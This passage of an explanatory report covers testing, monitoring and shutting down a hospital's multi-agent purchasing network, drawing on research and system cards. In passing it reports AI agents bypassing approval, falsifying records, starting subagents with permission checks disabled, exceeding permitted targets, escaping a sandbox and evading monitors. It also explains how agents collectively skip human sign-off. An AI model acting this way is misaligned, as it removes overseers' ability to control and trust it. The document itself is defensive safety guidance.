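The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider whether the whole plan was acceptable. When an agent with a broader role objected, the others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, even if it conflicted with their own work. To test whether its agents pass on objections, the hospital can give the stock agent a valid objection to each of 30 orders and count how many objections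 reach whoever makes the decision.

Shen and colleagues also varied the size, roles and links of 90 consulting teams and found that the ethics gap did not depend strongly on how they organised a team. The choice of model mattered much more. With Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a task about treating patients, but it stayed at 0.14 on news recommendation. GPT-4.1 scored poorly both alone and in teams. These models are now old, and the researchers chose tasks that reward bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often ordinary teams misbehave. But they give a buyer good reason not to assume that a model will behave the same way in a team as it does alone.

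### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose all 300 orders go through without a serious failure. If each order fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n clean runs, the limit is roughly 3/n. A single failure in 300 runs would raise it to 1.6%.

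At 400 orders a month, a limit of 1% still allows four serious failures a month. The hospital needs about 1,200 clean runs to show that there is at most one a month, and about 14,400 to show that there is at most one a year. These figures assume that staff recognise every failure. If they notice only 80%, the limit after 300 clean runs is 1.25%, not 1%.

Similar runs provide less evidence than independent ones. If the hospital runs 30 different orders ten times each and the repeats always turn out the same, it effectively has 30 runs and a limit of 9.5%. If the repeats are only partly alike, a common approximation is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per order and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent ones, and the limit is about 5%. Adding new suppliers, products and wordings is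 better than repeating the same orders.

The calculation needs independent runs, so the hospital has to reset all shared records after each order. But some failures develop only when records persist, as the notes between OpenAI's agents did. To look for these, the hospital has to simulate whole months without a reset, and each month counts as one run. After ten months without such a failure, the hospital can conclude only that the chance of one is below 26% a month. Getting this below 5% takes 59 months without a failure, or 23,600 simulated orders.

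Tests cannot cover every input. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify how a system will behave on an unlimited range of inputs. The result concerns the worst case, and Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals can be achieved under restricted conditions. The limits of testing are another reason to use messages in a fixed format. A finance agent that accepts only a supplier, an order number and an amount leaves far fewer inputs untested than one that reads free text.

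### What developers publish about groups

The companies that make the hospital's models may have done little testing of them in groups. Developers describe their tests in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety released with the model. In August 2026, Anderson wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards, apart from some basic tests of ability in the card for Claude Opus 5.

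The cards that followed in September largely fit this pattern. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on multi-agent work in its capabilities chapter, but none of the headings in its alignment assessment concerns groups. Anthropic did monitor its own use of Mythos 5.1 and found very rare cases in which the model started subagents with their permission checks switched off. It did this to finish users' tasks, not to pursue a goal of its own.

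After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement in the behaviour that started the incident. However, as OpenAI describes it, the test doesn't address whether hundreds of agents would recruit each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model reliable in other settings.

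Academic benchmarks don't fill the gap either. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works on evaluation, and the unsolved problems they list include how to isolate the effects of interaction. For now, whoever builds a network has to do most of the group-level testing.

### Agents that accept correction, in a group that does not

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a situation where an agent has its own reason to be corrigible. The agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It wants what the person wants but is unsure whether the action would be good. If the person always judges correctly, waiting prevents bad actions without preventing good ones, so it is never worse than acting at once.

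Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that a group of such agents can still fail to wait. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of two countries whose AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each system scores 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act at once. If one acts while the other waits, the first scores 4 and the second 2. With the other system switched off, each scores more by waiting (5) than by acting (4). But if a system expects the other to act, it scores more by acting too (3) than by waiting (2). Both acting at once is therefore a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

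The two countries are rivals, but the same thing can happen when agents share a goal. The main model assumes that the person sometimes makes mistakes and approves an action worth u with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is £1,000, the person approves an action worth £1,000 73% of the time, and one that loses £1,000 27% of the time. Waiting now has a cost, because the person may refuse something good. If the agent's estimate of u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait exactly when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β).

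Suppose the hospital has one agent that orders gloves and another that orders gowns, and each can order immediately or ask a manager first. Each expects its order to be worth £400, with σ and β both £1,000. The threshold is £500, so either agent would ask if it were working alone. Now suppose placing both orders saves an extra £150 on delivery. If the glove agent expects the gown agent to order, its own order adds £550, which is above the threshold, so it orders without asking. The gown agent reasons the same way, so both bypass the manager even though both want only what is best for the hospital.

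If the value of two actions is the sum of their separate values, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is. Agrawal and colleagues consider this an exception and found failures with many other ways of combining values. But not every interaction causes a failure. If each order had an expected value of £300, the delivery saving would raise it to only £450 for each agent, and both would still ask.

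The model makes the strong assumptions that the agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, have a single overseer and know each other's beliefs. Nobody tested language models. Communication might help, since an agent needs only one bit to say that it will wait, but an agent could also mislead the others about its intentions. For the hospital, the most important assumption is that agents can act without approval. If the payment system refuses any order that a manager hasn't approved, the hospital no longer depends on what the agents prefer, unless they find a way around the system.

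### One record for the whole network

Someone who reads each agent's record separately can miss harm that several agents have divided among themselves. The hospital therefore needs a single record of every message, tool call and change to a shared file, in chronological order. Ordinary software should write this record, and no agent should be able to edit it, because agents can falsify their own accounts, as some did in July.

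Each log entry needs the order number, the agent, the time and the sources the agent used, so that staff can trace a decision backwards. Suppose a supplier complains that £1,840 never arrived. Staff can trace the payment to the bank details it used, then to the intake agent that changed those details, and finally to the email that requested the change. If the email is fraudulent, they can trace forwards from it to every other payment that used the same details. Without the sources, they would have to check all the month's payments.

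Tracing can also reveal that a claim has no source. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent invented a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should contain 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had become corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover the list, although people kept telling them it had never existed. A joint record would have shown that the only source for the list was one agent's claim.

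Short messages make it easy to monitor all the agents together. The hospital's 20 daily orders take six messages each, and each message is at most 64 tokens long. A full day's messages therefore come to at most 20 × 6 × 64 = 7,680 tokens, which a monitoring model can read in one go. The suppliers' original emails add about 32,000 tokens, so it makes sense to include them one order at a time. The hospital should combine this monitoring with simple rules, such as an alert when two payments share an invoice number, and with the checks for signs of collusion.

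The monitor should rely mainly on what agents do, and less on their written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers told it to try. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model is harder to monitor.

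A monitor with access to everything is also a risk because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it brings sensitive information and control together in one place. The hospital's monitor should be able to alert staff and put payments on hold, but do nothing else. Most of its alerts may be false. If 4 of 400 orders a month are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 2% of the harmless ones, staff will see about 12 alerts, of which 3 or 4 are real. They can easily check that many, but they would soon ignore the alerts if the monitor flagged 20% of harmless orders, or about 79 a month.

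### How to stop the network

An alert is useful only if someone can act before the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose the monitor checks the record every 30 minutes and staff need up to an hour to respond. A payment could then leave the hospital 90 minutes before anyone intervenes. If the payment system holds every payment for two hours, staff have time to cancel a harmful one, and suppliers will hardly notice the delay. The hospital also needs someone on call to answer alerts. OpenAI monitors its own use of Astra with a system that pages people who can stop the work.

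When shutting down the network, it is safer to start by revoking the permissions that can cause the most lasting damage. If staff stop the agents first, requests already in the queue may still go through. If they stop only the stock agent, it can no longer hold orders, but the finance agent can still make payments.

1. Suspend the finance agent's right to pay, and cancel payments that the bank has not yet received.
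2. Block outgoing mail from the intake agent, so that no more information can leave.
3. Make supplier records and the inventory read-only.
4. Stop all four agents and prevent new ones from starting.
5. Save a copy of the joint record, the agents' files and the shared records.
6. Cancel every login and key that the agents used.
7. Give staff the list of open orders, with urgent supplies first.

Staff should carry out these steps in the payment system, mail server and harness, without asking the agents to cooperate. Step 3 matters because OpenAI's repairs in July left agents a place to write notes, and they soon started a new message board. Step 4 has to cover everything that runs under the hospital's account, because a list of known agents would miss any subagents they had started.

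Before restarting the network, staff can return the shared records to the last version they trust, which requires keeping regular copies. Reid and colleagues recommend such checkpoints for long-running tasks. Money already sent is harder to recover, so payments come first on the list. Staff should then restore permissions one at a time, leaving permission to make payments until last.

The hospital also has to practise stopping the network. In a drill, it can measure the time from the alert until the last permission is gone, and count the actions the agents complete in between. It should hold some drills when the person who designed the network is away.

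### Networks with more than one owner

All these measures assume that the hospital controls every agent. The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute starts from who controls what and distinguishes three tiers.

| Tier | New dangers | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent | Misunderstandings, errors that spread | Its own four agents |
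| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | Conflicting interests, including collusion | A supplier's sales agent joins under a contract |
| Open environment: nobody is in charge | False identities, damage to shared systems | The intake agent deals with unknown agents online |

Each tier adds its own dangers to those of the tiers before it, and the owner has less power to deal with them. In the first tier, the hospital can stop everything itself. In the second, it needs agreements about who shares records, who can halt trading and how to settle disputes. In the third, it can either restrict its agent to a few safe actions or deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. Dealing only with such agents requires reputation systems and registers of agents' identities, which are not yet widely established. An attacker can exploit them by creating many false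 identities that vouch for each other.

The framework's main strength is identifying who can act on each risk. This helps the hospital see that adding one supplier's agent is a bigger change than adding a fifth agent of its own. The framework is less useful for deciding how much protection is enough. Reid and colleagues present a selection of risks and controls, make no policy recommendations, and acknowledge that some oversight methods depend on features of today's models that may not last.

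The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is closer to a guide for a single organisation. It recommends that deployers limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. The hospital can follow this advice for its own agents but cannot carry out most of it on a supplier's behalf. Both documents are guidance, so a supplier could legally ignore them.

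The controlled markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose are more ambitious. In a "sandbox economy", agents trade with each other behind a barrier that fully or partly separates them from the ordinary economy. The market's rules govern every transaction, and auditors can inspect the records. This could give a network with many owners some of the control that the hospital has over its own agents, including the power to halt all trading at once.

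The hospital couldn't buy gloves in a fully sealed market, because real goods and money have to cross the barrier. With a partial barrier, safety depends on what gets through, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox through a service they needed for ordinary work. Somebody also has to run the market, and large suppliers may have more influence over its rules than a hospital does. The idea is most convincing on a small scale, where the hospital's agents and the suppliers' agents could exchange offers, with no offer binding until the hospital's own payment system had checked it.

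### A checklist for the hospital

| Check | What the hospital does | Condition for running the network |
|---|---|---|
| Combined permissions | Repeats the reachability check after every change | The agents cannot reach a forbidden outcome |
| Comparison with one agent | Runs the same 300 orders through both | The network breaks no more rules than the single agent |
| Missing agents and links | Removes each in turn | No payment goes out without a stock count and a request |
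| Hidden channels | Plants a six-digit code and cuts the link | The code never arrives |
| Objections | Gives the stock agent 30 valid objections | Staff or the coordinator act on all 30 |
| Rare failures | Runs 1,200 different orders | No serious failure, so at most about one a month |
| Failures that spread | Simulates ten months without a reset | None, though the risk could still be as high as 26% a month |
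| Joint record | Traces ten payments a month to their sources | Each leads to an original email and a stock count |
| Time to react | Holds payments for two hours | Staff can respond to any alert within 90 minutes |
| Stopping | Holds a drill every three months | The last permission is gone within 15 minutes |
| Outside agents | Treats a supplier's agent like any sender of mail | It has no permissions inside the network |
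| New models | Repeats the tests before any agent changes model | The new results meet the same conditions |
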